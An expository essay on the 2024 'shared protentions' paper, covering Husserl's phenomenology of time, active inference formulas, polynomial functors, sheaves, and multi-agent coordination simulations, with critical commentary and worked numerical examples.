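# Shared protentions: a category-theoretic account of shared goals among active inference agents

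## Background: active inference, Husserl on time, and the idea of a shared protention

A shared protention is an anticipation of the immediate future that several agents have in common. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, used the idea to explain what it means for a group to share a goal. They took the word "protention" from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, for whom it meant the implicit sense of what comes next that is part of every present experience. They modelled each member of the group with active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as one process of approximate Bayesian inference. They used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how parts compose into wholes, to state when the members' models fit together.

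*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* appeared in March 2024 in the journal *Entropy*, in an issue honouring Karl Friston, one of the paper's six authors and the main architect of active inference. Most of the six listed an affiliation with the research lab of VERSES AI, a company that hopes for networks of cooperating people and AI systems, but they wrote for a different audience. One referee complained in a published report that the intended audience was unclear, so the authors added a paragraph describing it. They call the audience "threefold" but describe only two groups: phenomenologists who want formal models of lived experience, and active inference modellers interested in consciousness. The authors ran no simulation, and they concede that the proposal is not yet a specific testable model.

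### Husserl and the melody

Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, the descriptive study of experience from the first-person point of view. His favourite example for the experience of time was a melody. Suppose a listener has heard the tones A and B, is now hearing C, and the tune is about to go on to D. She hears C as following from B, which followed from A, with something still to come. If each tone vanished from her awareness as it ended, she would hear unrelated sounds. If the earlier tones stayed with her exactly as they first sounded, she would hear a chord. To illustrate the sense that something is still to come, Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, have the tune break off after C. The silence surprises the listener, so she must already have been expecting something else.

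Husserl called our awareness of the current tone in a melody the primal impression. Retention is our awareness of the tones that have just passed, as just past, and protention is our anticipation of the next one. All three occur together as aspects of a single moment, which Husserl called the living present. The expected tone fulfils the protention when it arrives, and an abrupt silence frustrates it.

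Retention differs from memory in that it is automatic and nobody can vary it at will, whereas a person can decide to recall a tune, and can slow it down or skip a phrase (*Phenomenology and Time-Consciousness*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Memory also depends on retention, since nobody could recall a whole tune without first hearing it as a whole. Bogotá (2023), in *Can the predictive mind represent time?*, draws a similar contrast about the future. An expectation represents a coming event explicitly, whereas a protention is implicit. A listener who thinks "now comes the D" has added an expectation to the protention she already had.

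Husserl developed this view against Franz Brentano, who held that imagination supplies our sense of past and future. Husserl objected that there would then be no difference between hearing a tune and imagining one. Bogotá raises the same objection to predictive processing, a family of theories close to active inference, because its accounts of time treat the just-past and the about-to-come as things the mind represents. Anyone who puts protention into a predictive model therefore has to identify which part of the model is implicit in the way protention is.

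### Active inference in a small model

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. With *o* for an observation, *s* for a hidden state, *s′* for the state before it and *u* for an action, the model in the 2024 paper is a product:

P(o, s, u | s′) = P(o | s) · P(s | s′, u) · P(u)

The first factor is the likelihood, which links states to observations. The second gives the transitions from one state to the next under each action, and the last is a prior over actions. The agent never meets *s* directly. It keeps an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts that belief so as to lower a quantity called variational free energy. Leaving actions aside, this is

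F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The log evidence, ln P(o), is the logarithm of the probability of the agent's observation under the model. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the free energy F is an upper bound on the *negative* log evidence, −ln P(o). (The paper's text leaves out "negative", but its equations are right.) F also equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation.

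In a numerical version of the melody example, the listener knows two tunes that open A, B, C and thinks them equally likely. The first goes on to D with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The next note is D, to which her model gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so F cannot fall below −ln 0.55, about 0.60 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If she still thinks the tunes equally likely, F is about 0.86. If she raises her probability for the first tune to 0.82, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to that minimum.

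To choose an action, the agent needs a score for observations that it has not yet made. That score is the expected free energy:

G(u) = KL[Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c)] + E[H(o | s)]

The first term is the risk, the divergence of the agent's predicted outcomes under action *u* from its preferred outcomes. The preferences are a probability distribution over observations, usually written C. The second term is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) shows that the formula is built to resemble the one for F, with risk in place of complexity and ambiguity in place of accuracy. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) points out that G is not, strictly, the free energy that the agent will register later, though the literature often describes it that way.

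Risk can be defined over hidden states, as in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), or over observations, as Albarracin and colleagues define it. The difference is often small for a single agent, but it can matter between agents, because two people on opposite sides of a table may want the same arrangement of it and would have to prefer different views.

The agent then turns scores into choice probabilities with the softmax function, which makes P(u) proportional to exp(−γ·G(u)). The number γ, the precision, sets how strictly the agent follows the scores. Take an agent that prefers two outcomes in the proportions (0.9, 0.1) and has two actions, with no ambiguity in either:

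| Action | Predicted outcomes | Risk, in nats | Probability of choice at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 | about 0.87 |
| Second | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 | about 0.13 |

At a precision of 1 the first action's share would be only about 0.61.

A preference here is a target distribution that the agent tries to match. Both *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) and *Normative active inference* (2025) describe low risk as getting closer to what the agent wants, which holds for these two actions but not in general. An action that guaranteed the preferred outcome, with predictions (1, 0), would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, which is higher than the first action's 0.04. We can see why by writing G as the negative of the sum of the outcomes' expected value and the information the agent expects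 to gain. A certain outcome has a higher expected value but gives the agent no information.

### Where protention sits in the model

Albarracin and colleagues pair Husserl's terms with the parts of such a model, building on a mapping that some of them published in 2022.

| Part of the model | Counterpart in Husserl |
|---|---|
| Observations | "Hyletic" data, the raw material of sensation, which limits what a person can perceive but which she does not herself perceive |
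| Hidden states | The perceptual experience that the agent infers from those data |
| Likelihood matrix (A) and transition matrix (B) | Sedimented knowledge, the background understanding that past experience has left behind |
| Preferences (C) | Fulfilment or frustration |
| Initial beliefs (D) | Prior beliefs that earlier experience has shaped |
| Habits (E) | The horizon of prior expectations about what to do |

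Protention has no row of its own in the table. The authors place what a person protends in the model's parameters, chiefly in the sedimented knowledge, and separate it from the explicit predictions the agent works out from moment to moment. This partly meets Bogotá's demand for something implicit.

In the melody example, 0.9 and 0.2 are parameters learned from many earlier hearings. The 0.55 probability of D is a prediction that the listener's model computes from those parameters and her current uncertainty about the tune. A second listener might know the same two tunes badly and give D a probability of 0.55 after either of them. Hearing the next tone would make the first listener fairly sure which tune is playing but leave the second as uncertain as before. If the parameters carry the protended content, the two listeners do not share a protention, even though their predictions were the same.

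Bogotá and Djebbara instead place protention in the equation the agent uses to update its beliefs about states. The updated belief is a softmax of the sum of three terms, which they label protention, primal impression and retention. On their mapping, protention changes at every step, and agreement between agents at a given moment would look much more like a shared protention. Albarracin and colleagues cite this work but don't argue for their own placement over it. Elsewhere in their paper, they also describe protention as the anticipation of what the agent will sense next, which sounds closer to a prediction than to a parameter.

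### What the members of a group share

Husserl held that the structure of retention, primal impression and protention is the same in every conscious subject, so in one sense everyone already shares protention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this common structure is what allows two people to agree on the length of a fifty-minute lecture even if one found it endless and the other short. Because a structure common to all subjects cannot distinguish one group from another, Albarracin and colleagues reserve "shared protention" for shared content. Informally, people share a protention when past experience has left them with the same implicit ways of anticipating and handling a situation, so that they come to see and act alike without spelling anything out. The paper's later, formal criterion is whether the agents' world models fit together.

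The preprint, *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2023), allowed a shared protention to consist of "isomorphic protentions" in agents who are not in contact with one another. The second referee objected that isomorphism is a matter of structure, which all protentions have in common, so the authors dropped the phrase and adopted the current wording.

The main example of common content is a white lab coat. Someone sees a person wearing one on a street near a hospital and guesses that this is a doctor. The observer may never have worn a lab coat, but the guess works because both people learned the same meaning for it from the culture around them. The example shows how a cue can draw on common background knowledge, but the observer and the doctor are not doing anything together.

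The worn path across a park comes closer to joint behaviour. People who cut across the grass leave a track, which leads later walkers to do the same. The authors use the term "deontic value" for the degree to which seeing a behaviour prompts an agent to adopt it. They also cite an active inference model of ants, in which pheromone trails play the same role as the track. The walkers need never meet, since earlier ones influence later ones through the track. But each may be heading home alone, so taking the same route doesn't mean they share a goal.

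### Is a protention a goal?

The second referee of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* pressed this point hardest. Protention in Husserl is passive and goes on whether or not a person is trying to achieve anything. The referee wrote, "We have protentions with or without goals, alone or with others," and then asked whether two people far apart who happen to reach for a cookie at the same moment share a protention, and if so, how their protentions interact.

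The objection is sound, and it applies to the model as well as to Husserl. In *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, Brette (2026) argues that active inference treats goals as predictions, when "to predict and to want are actually two different things". Someone who takes an umbrella has one goal, to be dry, and makes two predictions, that she will be dry with it and wet without it. The calculation of expected free energy largely avoids this problem. In the example above, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) are predictions, (0.9, 0.1) is the goal, and the agent compares them without confusing them.

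Keeping anticipation and preference apart creates a problem for the mapping, though. Fulfilment in Husserl means that what a person anticipated happens, whether or not she wants it to. A listener who is sick of the tune may be delighted when it stops after C, but the silence still frustrates her protention. Preferences therefore don't capture fulfilment. And if anticipations lie in the likelihood and transition matrices while goals lie in the preferences, agents can share anticipations without sharing goals. For example, two passengers hurrying toward the last free seat on a train both know what is about to happen, but they want opposite things.

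The authors agreed with the referee and replied that they should have called shared protentions a necessary condition for shared intentionality, the capacity to share intentions, beliefs and goals with others in order to coordinate. In the published text, they describe shared protentional content as "necessary for shared intentionality", and the referee accepted the revision. But the introduction still has the preprint's phrase "shared protentional goals".

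The reply does not settle the cookie case. Both people have presumably learned what cookies taste like and how to reach for one, so by the revised definition they may well share protentional content. But sharing it is only a necessary condition for acting together, and Albarracin and colleagues do not say what else is required. Contact between the two is an obvious candidate, and the worn path suggests that indirect contact might be enough. However, most people who eat cookies also learned to do so from a common culture, so a test that accepted indirect contact would count the two cookie eaters as acting together.

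The necessity claim also needs an argument. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs plainly share an intention. The one walking backwards anticipates the next step and the weight coming down on her, while the one above anticipates the pull and the turn at the landing. They need some shared knowledge of sofas, stairs and each other, but much of what each anticipates is different, and the job goes well because their anticipations fit together.

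## Agents that predict one another: polynomial interfaces and group boundaries

The two people on the stairs can carry their sofa because each anticipates what the other will do. Albarracin and colleagues use polynomial functors, a tool from category theory, to model agents that predict each other as well as their surroundings.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. Two morphisms compose into one whenever the first ends where the second begins. Every object has an identity morphism, which changes nothing when composed with another morphism, and how a chain of compositions is grouped does not affect the result. Sets and the functions between them form a category. A functor maps the objects and morphisms of one category to those of another, preserving composition and identities.

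### An agent that can close its eyes

An agent that can open its eyes and see light or dark, or close them and see nothing, has the polynomial y² + y as its interface. Each term stands for a configuration the agent can adopt, and the exponent counts the inputs it can receive in that configuration. Open eyes contribute y², and closed eyes contribute y because seeing nothing counts as one input.

As a functor, y² + y turns any set X into the set of pairs from X together with a separate copy of X. If X is the agent's set of internal states, each element of the result is a configuration plus a next state for every input that might arrive in that configuration. "Nothing" has to count as an input when the agent's eyes are closed, because with an exponent of zero the agent would have no next state and would stop permanently.

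An active inference agent with this interface predicts its configuration and its input together, so it spreads its probability over three pairs: eyes open and light, eyes open and dark, and eyes closed and no input, for example with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The usual formalism gives the agent a fixed Markov blanket, the boundary of actions and sense data through which it and its environment affect each other. With a fixed blanket, the two actions and two inputs make four pairs, so the agent has to assign a probability to seeing light with its eyes closed.

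### Nesting, tensor and hom

A morphism between interfaces describes how one system sits inside a larger one. Suppose the agent is in a room whose light switch is in the corridor, and passers-by can see its face through a window. From the corridor, the room has two configurations, eyes open and eyes closed, and each accepts two inputs, switch on and switch off, so the room's interface is 2y². The morphism from the agent's interface, y² + y, to the room's has a forward map, which passes the state of the agent's eyes out to the corridor, and a backward map for each configuration, which turns the position of the switch into what the agent sees. If the eyes are open, "on" becomes light and "off" becomes dark. If they are closed, the agent sees nothing in either case.

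The tensor, written ⊗, places two interfaces side by side. It pairs every configuration of one with every configuration of the other and multiplies their exponents, so two agents of this kind have the interface

(y² + y) ⊗ (y² + y) = y⁴ + 2y² + y

When both agents have their eyes open, there are four combinations of what they see. When only one does, there are two, and when neither does, there is one. Ordinary multiplication would add the exponents and give y⁴ + 2y³ + y², in which each joint input reaches only one of the agents.

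The smallest outer interface is y, which has one configuration and one input and represents a world with nothing outside it. A morphism from y² + y to y only determines what the agent sees when its eyes are open, so there are two morphisms, one for a lit room and one for a dark room. The hom polynomial [p, q] is itself an interface, whose configurations are these patterns of interaction, the morphisms from p to q. In each configuration, an input consists of a configuration of the inner system p and an input to the outer system q. Here [y² + y, y] = 2y², which represents two possible rooms, each of which receives as input whether the agent's eyes are open or closed.

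Once patterns are configurations, a system can move between them. Spivak (2026), in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, treats a fixed pattern as a system with one state and a changing pattern as a system with several. A room whose motion sensor turns off the lights some time after the agent closes its eyes would be an example of a changing pattern.

Albarracin and colleagues rely on the fact that [p, [q, r]] and [p ⊗ q, r] are the same up to relabelling. We can check this for p = q = y² + y and r = y.

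On the left, [q, r] is 2y², so we count the morphisms from y² + y to 2y². Each morphism assigns to the open eyes one of two outer configurations and one of the four functions from that configuration's two inputs to light and dark, which makes eight choices. It assigns to the closed eyes one of two configurations and the only possible function, which makes two choices. That gives 8 × 2 = 16 morphisms, each with 2 + 2 = 4 inputs, so the left side is 16y⁴.

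On the right, a morphism from y⁴ + 2y² + y to y picks one joint input for each of the four joint configurations. There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 such choices, and each has the four joint configurations as its inputs, so the right side is also 16y⁴. The general result follows from Spivak's rule that, for all polynomials, morphisms from a ⊗ p to q correspond exactly to morphisms from a to [p, q]. Applying the rule repeatedly moves p and q into or out of the brackets.

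Each of the sixteen patterns describes a world that two such agents might inhabit. In some, one agent sees light only while the other has its eyes open. Only two are ordinary rooms, one with the light on for both agents and one with it off for both. The number of patterns grows quickly, to 4,096 for three agents and more than four billion for four.

### From one agent's model to a group's

The usual generative model in active inference, with its likelihood and transition probabilities, is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To express one with polynomials, Albarracin and colleagues first describe a system with a set of states S and an interface p as a morphism from Sy^S to p. The forward map gives the configuration that each state produces, and the backward maps give the next state for each input. They then let the backward maps be stochastic, so that an input yields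 a probability distribution over next states. With O as the set of observations and U as the set of actions, a POMDP becomes a stochastic morphism

Sy^S → Oy^U

The forward map takes each state to an observation, and the backward maps are the transition probabilities P(s | s′, u).

The match is not quite exact, because the forward map is still an ordinary function. Each state fixes the observation, so the ambiguity term in the expected free energy is zero. The listener who expects D with probability 0.9 after one tune does not fit this form if the tune is her only hidden state. Smithe (2024) acknowledges this mismatch in *Structured Active Inference*, whose appendix defines these tools more fully, and resolves it by making the observation part of the state. The listener's state would then include both the tune and the current note.

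The roles of configurations and inputs change within the 2024 paper. In its introduction to polynomials, configurations are the agent's actions and inputs are its sense data. In Oy^U, configurations are observations and inputs are actions, because the system is now the agent's model of its environment, which receives actions and returns observations. The polynomial y² + y then no longer describes eyes, but it could describe a door that the agent sees either open, when it can go through or wait, or shut, when it can only wait.

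Taking the hom into y exchanges the two roles, but doing it twice does not always return the original interface. For example, y² + y becomes 2y² and then 4y². Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, prove that only polynomials of the form Ay or y^A are recovered after two applications. In this example, the interface loses the feature that made polynomials attractive, the ability to have different inputs in different configurations, since every configuration of 2y² and 4y² has the same inputs.

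An agent also needs a control system to choose its actions. If its model has the interface p, the control system has the interface [p, y], because systems with these two interfaces can always be joined into a closed world that runs without outside input. For p = Oy^U, a configuration of the control system is a plan, meaning a function from observations to actions.

All this assumes that the agent and its environment make up the whole world. An agent that believes it is in a group should expect the world to be closed only when everyone is counted. Albarracin and colleagues therefore replace y with the hom from the other agents' interfaces to y. The control system of agent *i* gets the interface [pᵢ, [⊗ⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ, y]], which by the result checked above is the same as [⊗ⱼ pⱼ, y]. The agent's generative model changes to match:

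Sᵢy^Sᵢ → ⊗ⱼ pⱼ

Each agent now believes that the hidden states depend on what everyone does and determine what everyone observes. It predicts the other agents' actions as well as its own. "Shared protentions" suggests nesting such models to any depth as a starting point for a formal theory of mind.

The door example shows how much this leaves open. Two agents who each face a door have sixteen joint plans. In four of them, each agent's action depends only on its own observation. In the other twelve, at least one agent acts on what the other sees, which it may have no way of knowing. "Shared protentions" also aims to describe agents that predict each other's beliefs, but a plan only links observations to actions. The plan would be the same whether someone waits at an open door because she thinks the room beyond is occupied or because she thinks it is empty and locked from inside.

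### Does a boundary make a group an agent?

A morphism from the tensor of the members' interfaces to some interface q gives the group its own boundary. The morphism determines which of the members' outputs reach the outside and how outside inputs reach the members. Together with the behavior of each member, it also determines how the group behaves.

None of this requires the group to believe or want anything. Niu and Spivak wire together a box that divides, a box that multiplies and two boxes that hold the constants 7 and 10. If started correctly, the assembly outputs 1, 4, 2, 8, 5, 7, the repeating digits of one seventh, with a zero between consecutive digits. Nobody would say the assembly has a goal, even though it has a boundary and does something that none of its parts does alone.

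Evidence of group agency would have to come from how the group behaves. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, fitted a model to a simulated group's choices, as a psychologist might do with a person's. The group repeatedly chose among three options that gave the preferred outcome with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member passed each outcome on to 4, 8, 16 or 100 active inference agents, who already knew the odds. Another collected their votes and chose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The researchers then used the group's observations and actions to estimate its action precision, which measures how reliably an agent takes the action it rates highest. They kept the members' precision between 0 and 1 because in tests they could not recover higher values from behaviour.

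| Experiment | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| All members have the same precision | Equal to the members' precision |
| Members differ in precision | Rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The group always takes the most popular option | Much higher than the members' average, especially in large groups |
| Members differ in which outcome they prefer | Much lower than the members' average |

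The first result follows from the voting rule, since the group's chance of choosing an option is the average of its members' chances. The last result matters most for shared goals. The group's model had the usual preference built in, and the researchers estimated only its precision. A group whose members wanted opposite things was therefore modelled as one indecisive agent with a single goal. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no preference would behave just like one with very low precision. They also set the group's boundary by hand, and note that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment.

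Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, tried to find the boundary in the simulation itself. They put 100 active inference "birds" on a grid. Each bird inferred its heading from those of its eight neighbours, and the birds' headings gradually aligned. To find the flock's Markov blanket, the researchers built a graph linking birds that had flown in the same direction. They used an eigenvector of the graph to split it into two communities and treated the birds near the dividing line as the blanket.

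This is weak evidence for a boundary. A Markov blanket makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once the blanket is known, and the procedure does not test for that. The researchers typically set the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 per cent of birds closest to the line, so they would find a "blanket" in almost any arrangement.

Maisto and colleagues also sent in a predator at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and again at step 35. Birds that noticed it, or noticed a frightened neighbour, flew off in random directions. Across 500 runs, excluding 32 in which the first scare had not worn off in time, alignment broke down sooner after the second attack than after the first. They suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a large flock. But fear spread in the same way both times, and a well-aligned flock has more alignment to lose. The birds were also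 still lining up at step 5, which would have hidden the early effects of the first attack.

The main result concerns synergistic information, which two sources carry together but neither carries alone. If two birds' headings matched whenever the predator was in the north and differed otherwise, we could learn whether it was in the north by seeing both birds, but not by seeing only one. In 1,000 runs, the researchers measured how much synergistic information each of the 4,950 pairs of birds carried about the predator's quadrant of the grid. Averaged over all pairs, the amount was significant only for the second predator. It was significant for both predators when the birds were adjacent, but for neither when they were seven cells apart.

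Maisto and colleagues call this implicit collective knowledge. The measurement shows that an observer could compare two birds and learn something about the predator that neither bird's heading reveals, but not that anything in the flock makes the comparison or acts on the result. They accept that no bird has a model of the flock and suggest that the flock is a model rather than has one, which is very different from two people having a joint goal for a sofa.

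### Is the category theory needed?

Two of the three referees of the 2024 paper asked what category theory contributes. One argued that hierarchical active inference, in which higher levels of a model set the context for lower ones, can already describe group dynamics in the original formalism. The other asked, "What is category theory buying us here?" and found no insight beyond those in the informal discussion.

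Albarracin and colleagues conceded that they had motivated the category theory poorly and added two subsections connecting it to standard active inference. They gave two reasons for keeping it. It makes the essential structure of an active inference system precise enough to extend to new settings, and it can express what it means to experience a world from one perspective and share that world with others. They wrote that doing this rigorously "is not possible in the classic framework".

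The eyes example supports the first reason but not the claim of impossibility. An ordinary POMDP can handle closed eyes with a third observation, "nothing", which has probability one when the eyes are closed and zero when they are open. The model then has six pairs of action and observation, three of them impossible, and makes the same predictions as the polynomial with three. An ordinary model can similarly include other agents by using joint actions and joint observations. Polynomials are tidier because they leave out the impossible cases. The result we checked as 16y⁴ also guarantees that an agent can count its companions, however many there are, as part of its environment or as part of its group without changing the model. Both properties help in building large models, but neither Waade and colleagues nor Maisto and colleagues needed polynomials for their simulations.

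Hierarchical models are not a decisive argument against category theory either. Smithe shows that they are a special case of the polynomial construction, which also allows one agent to manage several others. But when a referee doubted that there are categories inside an agent, Albarracin and colleagues replied that category theory applies to anything with mathematical structure. If so, we learn nothing particular about social agents from the fact that it applies to them.

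Polynomials give little support to the second reason, about perspectives. Every agent's model in the group has the same interface, so perspectives can differ only in the agents' hidden states and the probabilities they assign. One agent may be certain that the room is lit for both of them while the other is certain that it is dark for both, and both models still have the right type. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the formalism so far pushes the agents' beliefs to be compatible, and they use sheaves for that.

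## When world models fit together: sheaves and agreement

Albarracin and colleagues think the members of a true collective must do more than predict one another. Their world models should also overlap and be cohesive enough for common intentions to develop. The paper makes this precise using sheaves, a mathematical tool for tracking how data on the parts of a space combine into data on the whole.

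### The gluing condition

A sheaf assigns a set of possible data to each region of a space. When one region contains another, a restriction map turns data for the larger region into data for the smaller one. On a weather map, for example, the data for a region could be the temperature at every point, and restricting to a smaller region means dropping the temperatures outside it.

A sheaf must also satisfy two conditions, which Schmid (2025) states in their standard form in *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems*. Both apply when several pieces cover a region. First, if two data on the region agree on every piece, they are the same. Second, if the data on the pieces agree wherever two pieces overlap, some datum on the whole region restricts to all of them. Together, these conditions mean that local data that agree on overlaps combine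 into exactly one global datum.

The formal condition in the 2024 paper omits the premise that the data agree on the overlap. As written, any datum on one region and any datum on another must restrict to the same datum where the regions overlap. This would allow only one possible datum there, so two agents could never disagree about a place they both know. The paper's informal description does mention agreement on overlaps, so the omission looks like a slip in writing the condition down.

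The agents' models must be spatial before they can overlap. Albarracin and colleagues therefore attach each agent's interface to its state space, so that what the agent can do and observe depends on where it is. They then suppose that the agents' state spaces together cover a larger space, and ask whether the models glue into one "sheaf of world models". If the models glue, the agents inhabit a shared universe and, "with appropriate generative models", share protentions. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that otherwise the agents must disagree about something.

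The models being glued contain likelihoods and transitions. Preferences belong to each agent's separate control system, so the gluing criterion does not compare them. The two passengers hurrying toward the last free seat could therefore have models that glue perfectly, even though their goals conflict.

### Two agents and three places

Suppose a path runs past three places, a, b and c, and any of them may be flooded. One agent knows the stretch from a to b and gives a probability of flooding of 0.9 at a and 0.7 at b. Another knows the stretch from b to c and gives 0.7 at b and 0.2 at c. The data for a set of places are one probability per place, and restricting the data to a smaller set drops the places outside it. The agents overlap only at b, where they agree, so their data glue into a single assignment of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for the whole path. If the second agent gives 0.3 at b instead,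 no assignment for the whole path restricts to both agents' data, so the data do not glue.

Albarracin and colleagues point to tools from sheaf theory for overcoming such disagreements. One is sheaf diffusion, which works on a network of agents. Each link in the network has a space in which two neighbours compare notes, and restriction maps pick out the part of each agent's state that they compare. In this example that part is the probability of a flood at b. With x₁ and x₂ for the two agents' values, each step of diffusion is

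x₁ ← x₁ − η(x₁ − x₂)  and  x₂ ← x₂ − η(x₂ − x₁)

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.25, the values 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.55 and 0.45. The gap halves each time, and both values approach 0.5. The probabilities for a and c stay as they were, so the agents end up with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

Hanks, Riess and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multi-agent Coordination over Cellular Sheaves*, proved that, under mild conditions, diffusion leads to the consistent state nearest to where the agents started. That state need not be near the truth. If b floods on seven days out of ten, the first agent started with the right number and diffusion moved it away. Both agents move by 0.2 even if the first has passed b a hundred times and the second is guessing. And if both say 0.7 about a place that never floods, diffusion changes nothing, because they already agree.

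### Three agents who agree in pairs

The claim that a failure to glue means disagreement also needs testing. Take three lamps, A, B and C, and three agents who each model a different pair. Each agent believes that both its lamps are on half the time and that the two are never in the same state. The agent that models A and B, for example, gives probability one half to "A on, B off" and one half to "A off, B on".

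Any two of these agents share exactly one lamp and agree about it completely, but no joint distribution over the three lamps fits all three models. A lamp has only two states, so at least two of the three lamps must always match. The probabilities that A matches B, B matches C, and A matches C must therefore add up to at least 1 in any joint distribution, whereas in the agents' models they add up to 0.

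The gluing condition does not guarantee a global model here, even though the data agree on every overlap, because joint probability distributions do not form a sheaf. A joint distribution can be restricted to some of its variables by summing over the others, but distributions that agree on overlaps may have no global version, or more than one. For example, if one agent models a fair coin and another models a second fair coin, the coins could be independent or could always match. The flooded path example did not have this problem because the agents gave one number per place and had no beliefs about how the places vary together. Generative models in active inference are joint distributions, so the problem matters for them.

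Diffusion does not reveal the problem either. When each pair of agents compares probabilities for the lamp they share, every difference is zero, so no agent changes its beliefs. Yet all three would have to change their beliefs to agree on a joint model that treats the lamps alike. In such a model, each pair of lamps can differ with probability at most two thirds, but each agent believes its own pair differs with probability 1.

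Whether this counts as disagreement depends on what the word means. No two agents disagree about anything they both model. We could say that the three disagree collectively, but if "disagreement" means a failure to glue, that is true by definition. Albarracin and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Abramsky and Carù that has "contextuality" in its title and "A General Theory of Disagreement" as its subtitle. In quantum physics, results are contextual if they agree wherever they overlap but have no common joint distribution. If contextuality is a kind of disagreement, then the lamp example is also a case of disagreement.

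The distinction matters for agents trying to reach a consensus. If someone could look at all three lamps at once, at least one agent must be wrong, but the agents cannot discover this by comparing their beliefs about each lamp. If only two lamps can ever be checked at a time, and checking affects them, all three agents could be right. In that case, the lamps would have no single joint state for the agents to share.

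### Sheaves in engineering

Engineers already use sheaves to coordinate groups of agents, partly because sheaves let neighbours fit together without being the same, like the two people carrying a sofa. The framework of Hanks and colleagues lets the designer require two neighbours to match, to keep a fixed displacement or to stay a fixed distance apart. They simulated three vehicles moving in a plane from random starting positions and velocities. The vehicles managed to line up along one axis while following separate targets on the other, to form a triangle, to flock at a set distance from each other, and to move in formation with a leader. Hanks and colleagues also formulated a task for teams of aerial, surface and underwater vehicles, but did not simulate it.

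Seely, Cupiał and Jones (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM*, had neural networks learn what neighbouring agents should agree on. Each agent saw only a small part of a problem. For Sudoku, each row, column and box had its own agent, 27 in all, and agents that shared cells could communicate. The system solved 92.6 per cent of the puzzles. A more standard message-passing network with about the same number of parameters solved 10.7 per cent, and one about four times as large solved 34.7 per cent.

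The researchers also varied what the agents had to agree on. In the maze task, each agent saw a three-by-three-pixel patch. In the digit task, the agents had to recognise a handwritten digit from patches of the same size.

| What neighbours must agree on | Mazes solved | Sudokus solved | Digits recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no coordination) | 0% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Their entire states | 0% | 6.1% | 64.2% |
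| A learned summary, by rules common to all agents | 8.9% | 92.5% | 82.4% |
| A learned summary, by rules adjusted to each agent's view | 99.8% | 87.5% | 98.5% |

Requiring agents to agree on everything worked badly in all three tasks, which gives some support for defining a shared world by compatibility on overlaps rather than by identical models. The digit recogniser also coped well with missing agents. With 30 per cent of the patches removed, it was right 69.1 per cent of the time, against 45.5 per cent for a conventional image network. Seely and colleagues caution that the method suits only tasks that divide into overlapping local problems.

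Both of these systems have fixed communication networks. Fallin, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Cellular Sheaf Framework for Multi-Agent Systems with Switching Communication Topologies*, allow links to appear and disappear. They proved that agents can keep their error in tracking a moving target within a bound, provided the links available over each stretch of time are jointly sufficient. In 60-second simulations of five agents, the average error grew as the agents spent longer disconnected.

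None of these three projects uses active inference. The vehicles minimise quantities such as control effort, and the neural networks learn from problems with known answers. In the Sudoku task, agreement is useful because training uses those answers to reward the agents for agreeing on the correct solution. Albarracin and colleagues leave demonstrating consensus-building among active inference agents to future work.

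### Agreement without evidence

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which active inference agents reached agreement for bad reasons. Albarracin and Pitliya, the first two authors on *Shared protentions*, also contributed to this work. The agents searched for an object on a graph of connected locations. Each agent could tell with 80 per cent reliability whether the object was at its own location. The agents also sent each other their current beliefs about where the object was, and treated the messages they received as further observations.

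In one simulation, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. The researchers restricted the agents' movement so that they couldn't gather more evidence about its location. The agents still became more and more confident, an effect that Çatal and colleagues call an echo chamber.

It happens because a reported belief already includes the sender's prior, so a receiver with the same prior counts it twice. For example, suppose two agents each give a location a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and neither observes anything new. At each exchange, each agent multiplies its own odds by the other's. The odds go from 1.5 to 2.25, then to 5.06 and 25.6, so after three exchanges both agents are 96 per cent sure.

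These two agents agree exactly at every step, so their beliefs would pass a gluing test even as they became less and less justified. Sheaf diffusion would have left both beliefs at 0.6, because it averages the agents' values instead of multiplying their odds.

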